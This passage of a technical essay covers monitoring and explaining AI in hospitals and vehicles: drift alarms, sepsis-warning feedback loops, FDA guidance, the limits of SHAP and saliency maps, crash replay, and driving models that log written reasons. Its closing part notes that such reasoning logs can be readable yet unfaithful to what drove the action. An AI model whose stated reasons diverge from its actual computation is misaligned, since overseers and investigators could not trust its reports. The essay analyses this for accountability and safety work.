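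That experiment used stored images, and nobody's treatment depended on the alarms. More recent work in radiology has moved towards continuous monitoring. According to *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, a study of drift monitors that need no confirmed outcomes, researchers have applied statistical process control to out-of-distribution images. This method, first used in factories, plots a number every day and raises an alarm when the number leaves its usual range. For example, if 2 of 100 daily images normally count as unfamiliar, a common rule would raise an alarm at 7. Another group used an ensemble of monitors to assess, in real time, a device that detects bleeding inside the skull. If several models process the same scan, the hospital can track how often they disagree with the device without waiting for a diagnosis, though models trained on similar images may make the same mistakes.

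The title of that study distinguishes between detectable, relevant and harmful changes, which is the distinction that matters most to a hospital. A new brand of X-ray machine may be detectable in the images but irrelevant to the diagnosis, and a relevant change may still do no harm. A drift test alone shows only that a change is detectable. The study also cites current guidance that every monitor should have a declared response, so that staff know in advance whether an alarm means investigating further, warning users or switching the device off.

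### Warnings that change the outcome

For some devices, confirmed outcomes are unreliable even when they arrive. One example is software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If it issues a warning and staff give antibiotics early, the patient may never develop sepsis. The record then shows a warning but no sepsis, as it would for a false alarm.

Suppose the software warns about 100 patients in a winter, 60 of whom would develop sepsis without early treatment. The staff treat all 100, and treatment prevents half the cases. Only 30 patients develop sepsis, so 30 percent of the warnings appear correct in the records, although 60 percent were. An analyst who compared these records with an earlier trial in which nobody acted on the warnings would wrongly conclude that the software had become half as accurate.

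A real decline can be hidden in the same way. In the example's second winter, the software has got worse. The staff are tired of warnings and act on only two-thirds of them.

| | First winter | Second winter |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | 100 | 100 |
| Patients with a warning who would develop sepsis if untreated | 60 | 45 |
| Share of them treated early | All | Two-thirds |
| Patients with a warning who develop sepsis | 30 | 30 |
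| Apparent share of correct warnings | 30% | 30% |
| Sepsis without a warning | 20 | 35 |

The apparent accuracy of the warnings is identical in both winters. Fewer patients were really at risk, but the staff also prevented fewer cases.

The last row is more useful because nobody can act on a warning that never came, so this distortion has little effect on missed cases. A hospital could track missed cases per thousand patients, but this rate can also mislead if the hospital starts admitting more seriously ill patients.

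Warnings can also distort the record in the opposite direction. They prompt staff to order blood cultures and antibiotics, and some definitions of sepsis used with hospital records count these orders as evidence of a suspected infection, so a warning can help produce the sepsis label that later confirms it. Similarly, a radiologist who sees the software's mark on an X-ray before writing the report may agree with it more often. If the hospital then uses the report as the correct answer, the software is partly being compared with its own output. Kore and colleagues avoided this because they ran their model on archived images.

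The cleanest solution would be to withhold a random share of the warnings and see what happens to those patients, but for sepsis this is very hard to justify once anyone believes that the warnings save lives. A hospital can run the software silently before launch, which gives an undistorted baseline but no undistorted measurements later. After launch, the log can still record when each warning appeared, whether anyone opened it, and what treatment followed and when. Analysts need these entries to compare patients whose warnings staff acted on with those whose warnings staff ignored. This comparison is weak, since staff tend to ignore warnings about patients who look well.

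### What the FDA asks of manufacturers

The FDA has settled few of the many questions it has asked about monitoring. Its main document on the subject, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is a draft labeled "Not for implementation", and its recommendations would not be binding even in final form. The draft covers the whole life of a device and includes maintaining performance over time in risk assessment. Cardiac Interventions Today's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance for Development of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) reported that when the draft came out in January 2025, the agency specifically invited comments on its approach to performance monitoring, including the use of a monitoring plan to reduce risk.

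In September 2025 FDA asked about methods that hospitals already use at scale to monitor devices. It observed that many devices are evaluated mainly with retrospective tests or static benchmarks, which are not designed to predict behaviour in changing conditions. Its questions covered metrics, data sources such as health records and device logs, the balance between expert review and automatic monitoring, and the effect of users on performance. The two central questions were what should trigger a more intensive evaluation, and how companies define and respond to a decline. To answer the second, a company would have to choose numbers like those in the sample-size calculation, and FDA proposed none. It stated that the request was neither guidance nor a change of policy.

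Distinguishing data drift from concept drift helps with monitoring, although the request uses both terms, along with model drift, as common names for the same changes. Data drift is a change in the inputs, which an MMD test can detect. Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, for instance when a new treatment makes the same symptoms less dangerous. It may show up only in confirmed outcomes.

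According to the trade magazine 24x7, the American Hospital Association told the FDA that monitoring should not be "overly burdensome and resource-intensive". The association also pointed to disparities between hospitals. This concern is reasonable because a small hospital needs the same 822 confirmed cases as a large one and takes much longer to collect them. That is a good reason for having manufacturers pool data, rather than for monitoring less.

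In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images and can give different answers to the same question. The paper covers monitoring after sale, among other topics, and is open for comments until 19 October. According to Lenz (2026) in *Regulating a Moving Target*, it suggests three approaches: repeating benchmark tests periodically, having clinicians review a sample of outputs, and monitoring for declining performance.

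These approaches detect different things. A benchmark uses a fixed set of test cases, so a classifier with frozen weights will get the same score every time, however much the hospital's patients have changed. A benchmark is useful when the model may have changed, which is a real possibility with generative devices because many rely on a large model from another company. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA asks how device makers can detect and respond to updates of such models, for example through contracts or technical controls. Reviewing a sample of outputs does reflect the current patients, but it requires the sample sizes calculated above.

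The discussion paper also asks whether the agency could accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. In the X-ray example, this would mean accepting about 330 additional errors before a two-point fall was detected. That may be reasonable for software that sorts a radiologist's worklist but not for software that sends patients home. Lenz recalls that the agency has suggested this trade before but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

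Existing quality rules don't fill the gap. Lenz explains that they require new verification after release when the design changes, but performance can drift without a design change. She thinks the ideas for control after sale may require new legal powers, and the discussion paper leaves that question open.

Covington estimates that final rules for generative devices could be months or years away. The older draft may be finalized sooner. On 1 October 2026, when that draft was almost 21 months old, the FDA listed completing it among its top priorities for the next twelve months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

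### Trending the explanations

A hospital could also follow the model's explanations over time. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) proposes this for Britain's National Health Service (NHS). Two NHS standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use the software, already require a hazard log, a safety case and monitoring after deployment, but they do not define what evidence an AI system should provide about its reasoning. Gigiu would add explanations at five checkpoints, from the first hazard analysis to monitoring in use, without creating new documents.

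At the last checkpoint, staff would regularly compare which inputs influence the model most and check whether its explanations still fit the clinical logic they approved. One suggested method is SHAP, which divides a model's output for one patient into a contribution from each input. Averaging the size of these contributions over many patients gives the importance of each input.

To interpret a change in importance, it helps to look at the simplest case. If a model just adds up weighted inputs that vary independently, the SHAP contribution of input *i* is

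φᵢ = wᵢ (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ)

where wᵢ is the weight, xᵢ the patient's value and x̄ᵢ the average in a reference group. Suppose a sepsis score rises by 0.5 for each unit of lactate, a substance in the blood that often increases in sepsis, and patients differ from the reference average by 0.8 units on average. The importance of lactate is then 0.40. Later the hospital begins to measure lactate in all patients and not only the sickest. The typical difference shrinks to 0.4 units and the importance to 0.20. A safety officer might conclude that the model has begun to neglect lactate, but its weight is still exactly 0.5.

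The same reasoning applies to a neural network with frozen weights, although the formula does not. The network itself does not change, so a change in its average explanations must come from the patients' data or from the explanation method, for instance if someone updates the reference group. Tracking explanations over time is therefore mostly another way to monitor inputs.

Tracking feature importance does have an advantage over an MMD test, because its results have names that clinicians understand. If the laboratory connection fails and the software replaces every missing lactate value with the reference average, the importance of lactate drops to zero, and staff know where to look. An MMD alarm on 512 unnamed numbers would help them much less. But a daily count of missing lactate values would reveal the same fault more simply.

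Explanations cannot reveal concept drift, because SHAP uses the model's outputs, not the patients' outcomes. If surgeons start giving preventive antibiotics, patients with the same temperature and heart rate may develop sepsis less often. The model would still give them the same scores and explanations, but more of its warnings would be wrong. Gigiu expects shifts in explanations to indicate emerging bias or declining performance. This is plausible for some kinds of drift, but explanations cannot indicate a decline caused by concept drift.

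The proposal makes more sense when the model changes. A safety officer can run the old and new versions on the same 1,000 patients with the same reference group, so that any systematic difference in the explanations comes from the model. In Gigiu's simulated sepsis example, the first version relied too heavily on age and white blood cell count and too little on lactate and breathing rate. Retraining improved the balance. If the old imbalance returned in a later update, the officer would have good reason to delay that update, even if overall accuracy looked fine.

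Gigiu acknowledges that nobody has tried the framework in a working NHS service and that it calls for drift thresholds without setting any. SHAP and similar methods can give different results depending on how they sample the data, so a hospital would first have to run the explanations several times on the same patients to measure how much they vary from sampling alone. Kore and colleagues also point to growing statistical criticism of SHAP as an explanation of what features do. Gigiu therefore treats explanations as supporting evidence, alongside tests of performance, bias and safety.

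## Explaining a decision from its record: replay and explanation methods

An accident investigator has to explain a single decision, whereas a hospital monitoring a model can use averages over thousands of patients. The natural first step is replay, which means running the same model again on the recorded inputs. In the hypothetical crash where a camera network missed a pedestrian in a long dark coat for 3.6 seconds, the investigator would give the 40 or so recorded images to a copy of the network and check whether it misses her again. If it does, the investigator can inspect any of the network's internal values and test how changing the images affects its output.

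### What a replay needs

A replay reproduces the original decision only if five things are the same as they were in the car.

| Requirement | How it can be lost |
|---|---|
| Exact inputs | The recorder compresses the images or keeps only one camera of eight |
| Preprocessing | An update changes how the software crops, shrinks or brightens images before they reach the network |
| Model version | The manufacturer overwrites the old weights, or changes a threshold without changing the version number |
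| Carried-over state | The network still held information from images that the recorder has deleted |
| Repeatable arithmetic | The laboratory computer rounds differently from the chip in the car |

Engineers easily overlook preprocessing because they rarely think of it as part of the model. Different methods of shrinking an image, for example, produce different pixels. One method keeps only every second pixel, so a distant person's leg that is one pixel wide may vanish. Another averages neighbouring pixels, which turns the same leg into a faint grey line.

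Carried-over state is manageable if the network uses a fixed length of video. The driving system BADAS-3.0 works from two seconds of video, so a recording that starts two seconds before the decision includes all the images it used. An object tracker has no fixed limit on how far back it depends, because each estimate builds on the one before. The car can save the tracker's state every ten seconds or so, and the replay can start from the last state saved before the decision.

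Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result of a replay. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format cannot represent 100,000,001 and the computer rounds it down to 100,000,000. If the computer adds the 1 last, the result is 1. Graphics processors split long sums among many parallel units, and the order can vary from one run to the next. The differences are usually tiny, but if the detection threshold is 0.5, a pedestrian who scores 0.4999 in the car and 0.5001 in the laboratory would be detected only in the replay. Manufacturers can often force a fixed order, though this slows the computation somewhat, and they can keep a few computers of the type used in the car for replays.

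Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, would establish repeatability before release, using established safety-software methods such as formal specification and static code analysis. They see no role for explanation methods in this. If repeatability is not checked before release, investigators may discover only after a crash that the same image can give two different answers.

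The log should also contain the network's original outputs, because the investigator needs them to check the replay. If the scores agree to several decimal places in all 40 images, probably nothing important is missing. If they differ, the investigator knows that something has changed but not which of the five it was. A checksum of the weights, a short number that changes if the file does, at least shows whether the replay used the same version.

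### Storing the network's internal values

A manufacturer could avoid most of these problems by recording the network's internal activity in the car, but a large camera network might produce 50 million internal values per image. At 2 bytes each and 30 images a second, that is 3 gigabytes a second, or 10.8 terabytes an hour. Uncompressed colour images of the size SMIRK uses (752 by 480 pixels) would take 32 megabytes a second at the same rate, about a ninetieth as much. A successful replay regenerates all the internal values from these images.

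Stored internal values also don't show how the network would respond to a different input. They record its response to the dark coat, but finding its response to a pale one requires running the network. Their best use is probably as a further check on the replay, with only a small sample stored, such as one layer's values once a second.

In *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots*, Temel (2026) proposes a far smaller record. For each decision, a warehouse robot stores the objects it detected, the sensor data behind them, the actions it considered, the reason for its choice, and the conditions under which it would have chosen differently. In one simulated case, the robot stopped for a worker 1.5 metres away and recorded that it would have slowed down instead if the worker had been 2 metres away or more. Temel estimates that each decision takes 2 to 5 kilobytes, or 70 to 175 megabytes an hour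 at ten decisions a second. Storing six months of these records for 100,000 robots would still take more than 30 petabytes before compression.

Temel tested the design on 500 simulated decisions and reports that 98.1 percent could be reconstructed, but 23 could not, which makes the rate 95.4 percent. A decision counts as reconstructable if the log contains the action, the alternatives and the reason, whether or not the reason is true. The record also treats "pedestrian classification" as one step in the chain. It would be very useful for finding out why a planner ignored a known pedestrian, but for the woman in the dark coat it would contain no pedestrian and a consistent reason to keep driving.

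### A dark coat, hidden legs and two networks

To find out why the network missed the pedestrian, an investigator can use a feature-attribution method, which divides the output among features of the input, or a counterfactual test, which changes the input and reruns the network. Both need a numerical output. The system discards any box that scores below 0.5, but in a replay the investigator can read the score of the discarded box around her and use that.

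Suppose that score was 0.10. The investigator suspects the dark coat and the hidden legs. They edit the image to make the coat pale, the legs visible, or both, and rerun the network on each edited image. The table gives invented results for two networks.

| Coat | Legs | Score, network A | Score, network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pale | Visible | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Dark | Visible | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Pale | Hidden | 0.60 | 0.40 |
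| Dark | Hidden (the crash) | 0.10 | 0.10 |

SHAP, the attribution method that Gigiu suggested for hospitals, uses a rule from game theory. It starts from a reference, here the pale coat with visible legs, adds the features of the real image one at a time in every possible order, and averages the change in score from adding each feature. In network A, darkening the coat lowers the score by 0.10 if done first and by 0.50 if done after hiding the legs, so the coat's attribution is −0.30. Hiding the legs lowers the score by 0.30 if done first and by 0.70 if done after darkening the coat, so the legs' attribution is −0.50. The two attributions add up to the total change of −0.80.

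In network B, the coat accounts for a drop of 0.30 and the legs for a drop of 0.50, in either order, so the attributions are identical for the two networks. The counterfactual test gives different results. With a pale coat of the same length, network A would have detected the pedestrian, but network B would still have missed her.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a general result of this kind in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It covers attribution methods that are complete, meaning that the attributions add up to the change in the output, and linear, meaning that the attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of their attributions. SHAP has both properties, as does integrated gradients, which adds up the network's sensitivity to each pixel on the way from a blank image to the real one. For moderately rich classes of model, such as neural networks, these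 methods may do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves. For a specific question, running the model many times can do better. Some evaluations use completeness as a measure of faithfulness, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that complete methods pass that test trivially.

| Step | What the investigator can say | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
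| Replay | This network misses her in these images | Why |
| Attribution | Compared with a pale coat and visible legs, the hidden legs account for 0.50 of the fall of 0.80 | Which change would have led to a detection |
| Counterfactual test | If the coat is pale and nothing else changes, network A detects her | Whether it detects other people in pale coats, and how training produced the weakness |

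To make a counterfactual statement about the crash, the investigator also has to edit the whole sequence of images, rather than just one, and let the rest of the software run on the result. A car travelling at 50 km/h and braking at 8 m/s² needs about 12 metres to stop, so a detection would have prevented the impact only if it came at least nine images earlier.

The edit can also mislead. Lightening a coat by hand may leave a sharp outline that no camera would record, and the network may respond to that outline rather than the lighter color. To check for this, the investigator can lighten the coat in several different ways, lighten a patch of the field as a control, and film a dummy in a pale coat on the same road. These checks are slow, and an attribution method could save time by indicating which edits to try first, provided that its result reflects the network at all.

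### Early tests of saliency maps

On real images, attribution methods mostly produce saliency maps, which show the influential pixels. EASA also lists these maps among its explanation methods. For years researchers judged them largely by whether they looked sensible, but *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that this can be badly misleading.

The first check replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, which should completely change any map that explains what the network has learned. The second trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 percent of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. Plain gradients, which measure how much the output responds to a small change in each pixel, passed both checks. So did Grad-CAM,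 which draws a coarse heat map from one of the network's last layers. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that drops negative values, failed. Its maps stayed the same when the weights were randomised, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that needs no training.

After randomisation, the signs of the integrated gradients values no longer matched the originals, but the outline of a bird was still easy to see in the map. A certifier who saw a clear outline of a runway in such a map therefore could not conclude that the network had learned what a runway is.

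*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both checks to detectors, the networks that draw boxes around pedestrians. The checks can rule a method out but can't confirm that it is correct, because a method that passes depends on the weights in some way but may still mark the wrong pixels.

Methods that pass can also contradict each other. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists in American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had seen the results disagree. Most described disagreement as methods naming different top features, ranking them differently, or giving a feature opposite signs. Experiments with six methods on four datasets confirmed that disagreement is common. When the researchers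 showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations, in 86 percent of answers the data scientists either used a rule of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes an attempt to train models so that different explanation methods agree on them. An investigator would then not have to choose between conflicting explanations, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

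### Faithfulness tests since 2025

One way to test a saliency map is to delete the pixels it ranks highest and check whether the output collapses. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (Florez-Zela, 2026) applies this test to a pedestrian detector, using 300 detected pedestrians from each of two video datasets filmed from moving cars, PIE and JAAD. D-RISE produced the maps by covering random parts of the image 2,000 times and marking the regions whose visibility was associated with high scores. Deleting the marked pixels step by step gives a curve of falling scores, and a smaller area under that curve means a more faithful map.

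A larger area under the curve was meant to indicate a worse explanation, but the area also depends on the detection's starting score. A detection that starts with a score of 0.3 cannot leave much area under its curve even if the map is useless. The area correlated with the starting score at 0.70 in PIE and 0.82 in JAAD, so it measured the strength of the detection at least as much as the quality of the map. In PIE the average area was 0.083 for the least confident third of detections and 0.200 for the most confident third, but this difference does not establish that confident detections had worse explanations.

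Florez-Zela then compared only detections of similar strength. For detections in the middle of the strength range, the maps were still 0.034 to 0.048 less faithful in PIE than in JAAD, although the detector and the explanation method were the same. A manufacturer that has shown its explanations to be faithful on one set of roads therefore has to test them again on others.

The audit could include only pedestrians the network had detected, because D-RISE needs a detection to explain. Florez-Zela lowered the score threshold to 0.001 to include very weak detections. A pedestrian detected with a score of 0.10 would qualify, but one for whom the network produced no box would not.

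A test on deepfake detectors suggests that explanations may be least useful for failures. In *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026), Grad-CAM maps were more faithful for image generators whose output the detector recognised better, with a correlation of 0.94 across 20 generators. Where the detector could not tell real from fake, the map had no measurable relation to the evidence the detector used. This matters because an investigator nearly always has to explain a case in which the network performed badly. However, the test involved deepfakes rather than pedestrians, and it measured faithfulness differently from Florez-Zela's.

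Another weakness of deletion tests is that they have to replace the deleted pixels with something, and *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of attribution methods depends heavily on the replacement. For example, painting the dark coat black hardly changes the image, so the coat appears not to matter, while painting it white may make it appear to matter a great deal. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, adds that results depend on the size of the deleted patches and on whether the test follows the score of the predicted class or of the correct one. For a missed pedestrian, the predicted class is "background" and the correct class is "pedestrian", so the choice changes what the test explains.

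The definition of faithfulness is still open. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three common criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. Two of these criteria are sufficiency, which is high if the network still gives its answer when it receives only the marked pixels, and comprehensiveness, which is high if the network no longer gives that answer when those pixels are removed.

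Suppose a network recognises a person from either a complete head or a complete pair of legs. A map that marks only the legs is sufficient but not comprehensive, because the network can still detect the person from the head when the legs are deleted. A map that marks half the head and half the legs is comprehensive, because deleting those halves spoils both cues, but it is not sufficient, because the halves alone don't produce a detection. Shanklin and colleagues argue that neither criterion is correct in general and that the purpose has to justify the choice. After ghost braking, an investigator wants to know what would have had to be absent for the car to keep driving, which favours comprehensiveness. Neither criterion helps much after a missed pedestrian, because the investigator then wants to know what would have had to be added for a detection.

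Manufacturers can influence faithfulness before a model is on the road. *Smaller is Better* (2025), a study of vision models for vehicles, found that normally trained networks produced consistently less faithful maps than pruned networks, which have had many of their weights removed. This helps only if the manufacturer ships the pruned network, because maps from a copy pruned after a crash would explain the copy rather than the network that was driving.

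Some researchers study the network's internal activity instead of the pixels. They break it down into features that people may be able to name, which attribution methods can then rank. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested such rankings for 116 features by pushing each feature up or down and measuring the effect on the output. In the simpler of two set-ups, SHAP's values correlated only moderately (0.26) with the size of the effect and not at all with its direction. The weights of a linear model did better on direction, with a correlation of 0.41. The features presumably belonged to a language model, since the tests acted on tokens. If camera networks behave similarly, an investigator could learn from SHAP that an internal "long coat" feature mattered, but not whether it made a detection more or less likely. The investigator could test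 that directly by pushing the feature up or down during a replay.

### Which explanations could meet the safety standards?

A faithful explanation can still be the wrong kind of evidence. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) examines what explanatory evidence is required by each of four publications on the safety of automated driving: ISO 26262, AMLAS (the University of York's guidance on assuring machine learning), ISO 21448 (on hazards that arise without any malfunction) and ISO/PAS 8800 (on AI in road vehicles).

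From these they derived 19 criteria for seven stages in the life of a system. Four apply to incident investigation, where the evidence must locate the fault, distinguish the root cause from its symptoms, show whether the trigger was already known, and support an update of the safety case. They then scored six kinds of explanation on each criterion, giving 2 points if the output could in principle satisfy it, 1 if it could do so partly, and 0 if it could not. A ranked list of features, for example, gets 0 for "directed chain of cause and effect" because even an accurate list doesn't show what caused what.

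| Method | Satisfies | Partly | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Causal tracing | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Counterfactual examples | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| SHAP | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Written reasons from the driving model | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 3 | 14 |

A structural causal model is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a formula for how each variable depends on those that point to it. For each stage, Priyadershi and colleagues subtracted the best score among the four other methods from the better score of the two causal methods, then divided by the maximum. This gave (8 − 3) / 8, or 62.5 percent, for hazard identification, and 50 percent each for incident investigation and data management. All three exceed the 30 percent threshold above which they regard causal methods as necessary. In the other four stages, including runtime monitoring, other methods did as well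 or better. Changing any single score by one step would not change which stages qualify.

They disclose two interpretive choices and concede that other readings would favour causal methods less. First, where a standard calls for cause and effect, they require evidence about the effects of interventions, in the sense of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and do not accept correlation alone. For example, people who carry lighters get lung cancer more often, but confiscating the lighters would not reduce their risk. An engineer could also read the clause as asking for a well-reasoned account of what led to what. Second, they take a requirement that companies identify insufficiencies in their data to include finding out which triggering conditions are under-represented.

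The scoring is also partly circular. One criterion requires a directed path, and a structural causal model gets full marks because it consists of directed paths by definition, even if every arrow points the wrong way. Priyadershi and colleagues acknowledge this and present the rubric as a test of which methods are admissible, not which are right. They did the scoring themselves, and all four work for NVIDIA, which sells computers for automated driving. They plan to have outside experts repeat the scoring.

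Their pilot experiment shows that admissible explanations can often be wrong. They added seven kinds of disturbance, such as fog, darkness and motion blur, to 1,996 real driving clips and measured how far the path planned by an NVIDIA driving model shifted. The structural causal model linked only three of the seven disturbances to the path, or four with a looser statistical threshold. It identified the cause from later signals correctly 30.4 percent of the time, slightly less than the 30.8 percent expected from always guessing the most common cause. SHAP put the actual disturbance among its top five features in 52.9 percent of the cases in which the path shifted but the driving model's written reasons stayed the same.

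In one clip, the car was approaching a stop signal at low speed when a change in brightness moved its planned path by 32 metres. SHAP ranked brightness eighth, and the causal model's anomaly signal pointed to a symptom further down the causal chain.

A much simpler method, comparing the planned paths with and without each disturbance, found all seven. Priyadershi and colleagues applied the disturbances to the clips themselves, so the comparison is an experiment. Its result is causal in the sense they demand, although they call it correlational. It doesn't reveal the steps in between. An investigator makes the same comparison when replaying a decision with edited images. The result also fits the conclusion of Bilodeau and colleagues that repeated runs can work better than elaborate attribution.

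### Interpretable models, validation or partial evidence

Researchers have drawn very different conclusions from these difficulties. Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that developers should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. As Jia and colleagues summarise her objection, a post hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model completely, nobody would need the model. An interpretable model, such as the four-second rule in the emergency brake, is its own explanation, so the question of faithfulness doesn't arise and the tests described above, with their arguments over black or white patches, are unnecessary.

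The accuracy lost by using an interpretable model depends on the task. Jia and colleagues compared six kinds of model for predicting when an intensive-care patient can come off a ventilator. A convolutional neural network reached an AUROC of 0.923, and the best interpretable model, logistic regression, reached 0.827. Given one patient who is ready and one who is not, the network would rank them in the wrong order about 8 percent of the time and the regression about 17 percent. That is a lot of accuracy to give up for readability. But logistic regression did as well as or better than the other three opaque models, so a developer who assumes that opaque models are more accurate may give up readability for no gain. Rudin's position is harder to defend for camera images, where hand-written rules have failed.

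A newer approach builds large networks whose explanations are reliable by design. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for a faithful attribution. It must predict what happens when someone changes the input, and the changes must be of a kind included in the model's training data. Deletion methods usually break the second condition. For example, they may black out squares in a street scene, and ordinary camera images don't contain such squares. A developer could add images with blacked-out squares to the training data, so that later deletion tests would use inputs of a kind the network was trained on.

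Marzyeh Ghassemi and two co-authors called explainable AI in health care a false hope, at least with current methods, in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021, and argued for thorough validation instead. Medicine has a good precedent for this, since doctors prescribe some drugs because trials have shown that they work, without fully understanding how. An error rate measured on thousands of patients shows how well the model performs, but a heat map for one patient may reflect little more than the edges in the image. A doctor who finds the map convincing may be less likely to notice that the model is wrong. Explanations also describe only what the model did, so if a map shows that the network used the lower left corner of an X-ray, someone still has to judge whether it should have.

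Validation is weaker where failures are rare or conditions change. Engineers would need about three billion error-free test cases to show with 95 percent confidence that a system errs less than once in a billion decisions. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, argue that certification therefore needs "trust by understanding" as well as trust by performance. They say that a model that relies on physically meaningful features is more likely to handle untested situations, and that after a failure, auditors need to know what went wrong. They accept that a perfect model would need no explanation. They also warn that explanations can create a false sense of understanding and need to be validated too. Their article is an opinion piece without experiments.

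Jia and colleagues take a position between these and treat explanations as one kind of evidence in a safety case. They demonstrated this with the ventilator network. An attribution method ranked sedation, the oxygen supply, the ventilator mode and two airway pressures as the most important inputs and gave age, gender and ethnicity almost no importance, which agreed with clinical guidance. A different technique estimates how much each training example influenced a given prediction. Three of the 15 most harmful examples it identified were patients who had needed the tube again within 48 hours, and the team left such patients out of the training data. This technique was useful because including these patients changed the overall accuracy only slightly, so an accuracy figure would hardly have revealed the problem.

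They also used counterfactual examples to test how easily the prediction could flip. For one patient, the network gave a score of 0.93 for staying on the ventilator. The search found three altered versions of her data that brought the score below 0.5, and each changed at least five inputs. Jia and colleagues took this as a sign of robustness for that patient, but stressed that one patient is not enough. The inference is a little generous, because the search does not prove that changing fewer than five inputs would fail to flip the prediction. All three versions include a successful breathing trial, a lower pressure setting and a different ventilator mode, but Jia and colleagues do not report testing these changes one at a time.

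In the safety case, the explanations support the claims that the choice of trained model respects the safety requirement, that the network relies on clinically sensible inputs, and that it is robust. Other claims, such as those about the data and the correctness of the software, need other evidence, and Jia and colleagues expect that clinical trials will often be necessary too. The main attraction of giving explanations this limited role is that a flawed explanation weakens only one branch of the argument.

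Its weak point is the assumption that a ranking doctors find sensible shows how the network works. Adebayo and colleagues had shown four years earlier that an explanation can look sensible even when the network's weights are random. Jia and colleagues give reasons for their choice of attribution method but report no test of it on randomised weights, and they name the lack of agreed ways to evaluate explanations as a central difficulty. A safety case that uses an attribution should at least include this randomisation test and a few reruns with changed inputs.

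The dispute with Rudin is about how much accuracy an interpretable model loses, which developers can measure for each task by training one. Whether explanations add anything to validation is harder to settle, because that depends on how people use them. Researchers could test this by planting known faults in a driving network, such as a failure to detect people in long coats, and asking two groups of engineers to find them. One group would have test results and replay, and the other would also have attribution maps. If the maps did not lead to more correct diagnoses, or led to confident wrong ones, the result would support Ghassemi and her co-authors, and a manufacturer could spend the money for attribution maps on storing uncompressed images instead.

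## Systems that write down their reasons: driving models and software agents

Investigators use replay and attribution methods to find a reason after the event. Some newer models produce one before they act, by writing a few sentences about the situation. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and the system can log it with a timestamp. After the hypothetical crash with the dark coat, an investigator could read what the model had written while the pedestrian was crossing.

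Such models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token can depend on everything before it. If the reasons come before the action, they can influence it, unlike an object list produced by a side branch of an end-to-end network. But the action can also depend directly on the camera images and may in effect be determined before the model writes the first word, so the log may be unfaithful even though it is readable.

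### How Alpamayo-R1 learned to write reasons

NVIDIA describes a driving model of this kind in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). The model uses two seconds of video from two front cameras and the car's recent motion. It writes about 40 tokens of text, then plans a path for the next six seconds. A separate, smaller network computes the path from the main network's internal values for the images, motion and text.

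Recordings of ordinary driving contain no reasons, so NVIDIA had to add them. Its researchers found the explanations in existing datasets vague or superficial ("sunny weather"), and some cited events that happened only after the decision. For the new labels, a human annotator works in four steps:

1. Go to the moment about half a second before the car changes its behaviour.
2. Watch the two seconds before that moment and note everything that might matter, such as a pedestrian or a red light.
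3. Watch the next six seconds and choose at most one decision about speed and one about steering from fixed lists, for example "yield" or "lane change".
4. Write a short text that links the decision to the things noted in step 2.

The dataset contains 700,000 video segments. People checked about a tenth of the labels, and language models such as GPT-5 produced the rest by a similar procedure. GPT-5 also graded a sample of 2,000 by answering true-or-false questions about each label, and its answers matched those of human graders 92 percent of the time.

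Step 2 improves the labels by preventing annotators from citing later events as causes, but nobody asked the driver for their reasons. An annotator who saw a pedestrian at the kerb and then saw the car slow down would write that it slowed for the pedestrian, even if the driver was avoiding a pothole. In ISO/IEC's terms, the label is a justification but not necessarily a rationale. A model trained on such labels learns to write what an annotator would write about the scene, not to report its own computation.

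### Scoring the agreement between text and path

Training the model to imitate the labels did not ensure that its planned path matched its written reasoning. In one example, the text correctly described the car stopping and then continuing, but in the planned path the car stopped halfway and never resumed. NVIDIA therefore trained the model further with reinforcement learning, using three rewards.

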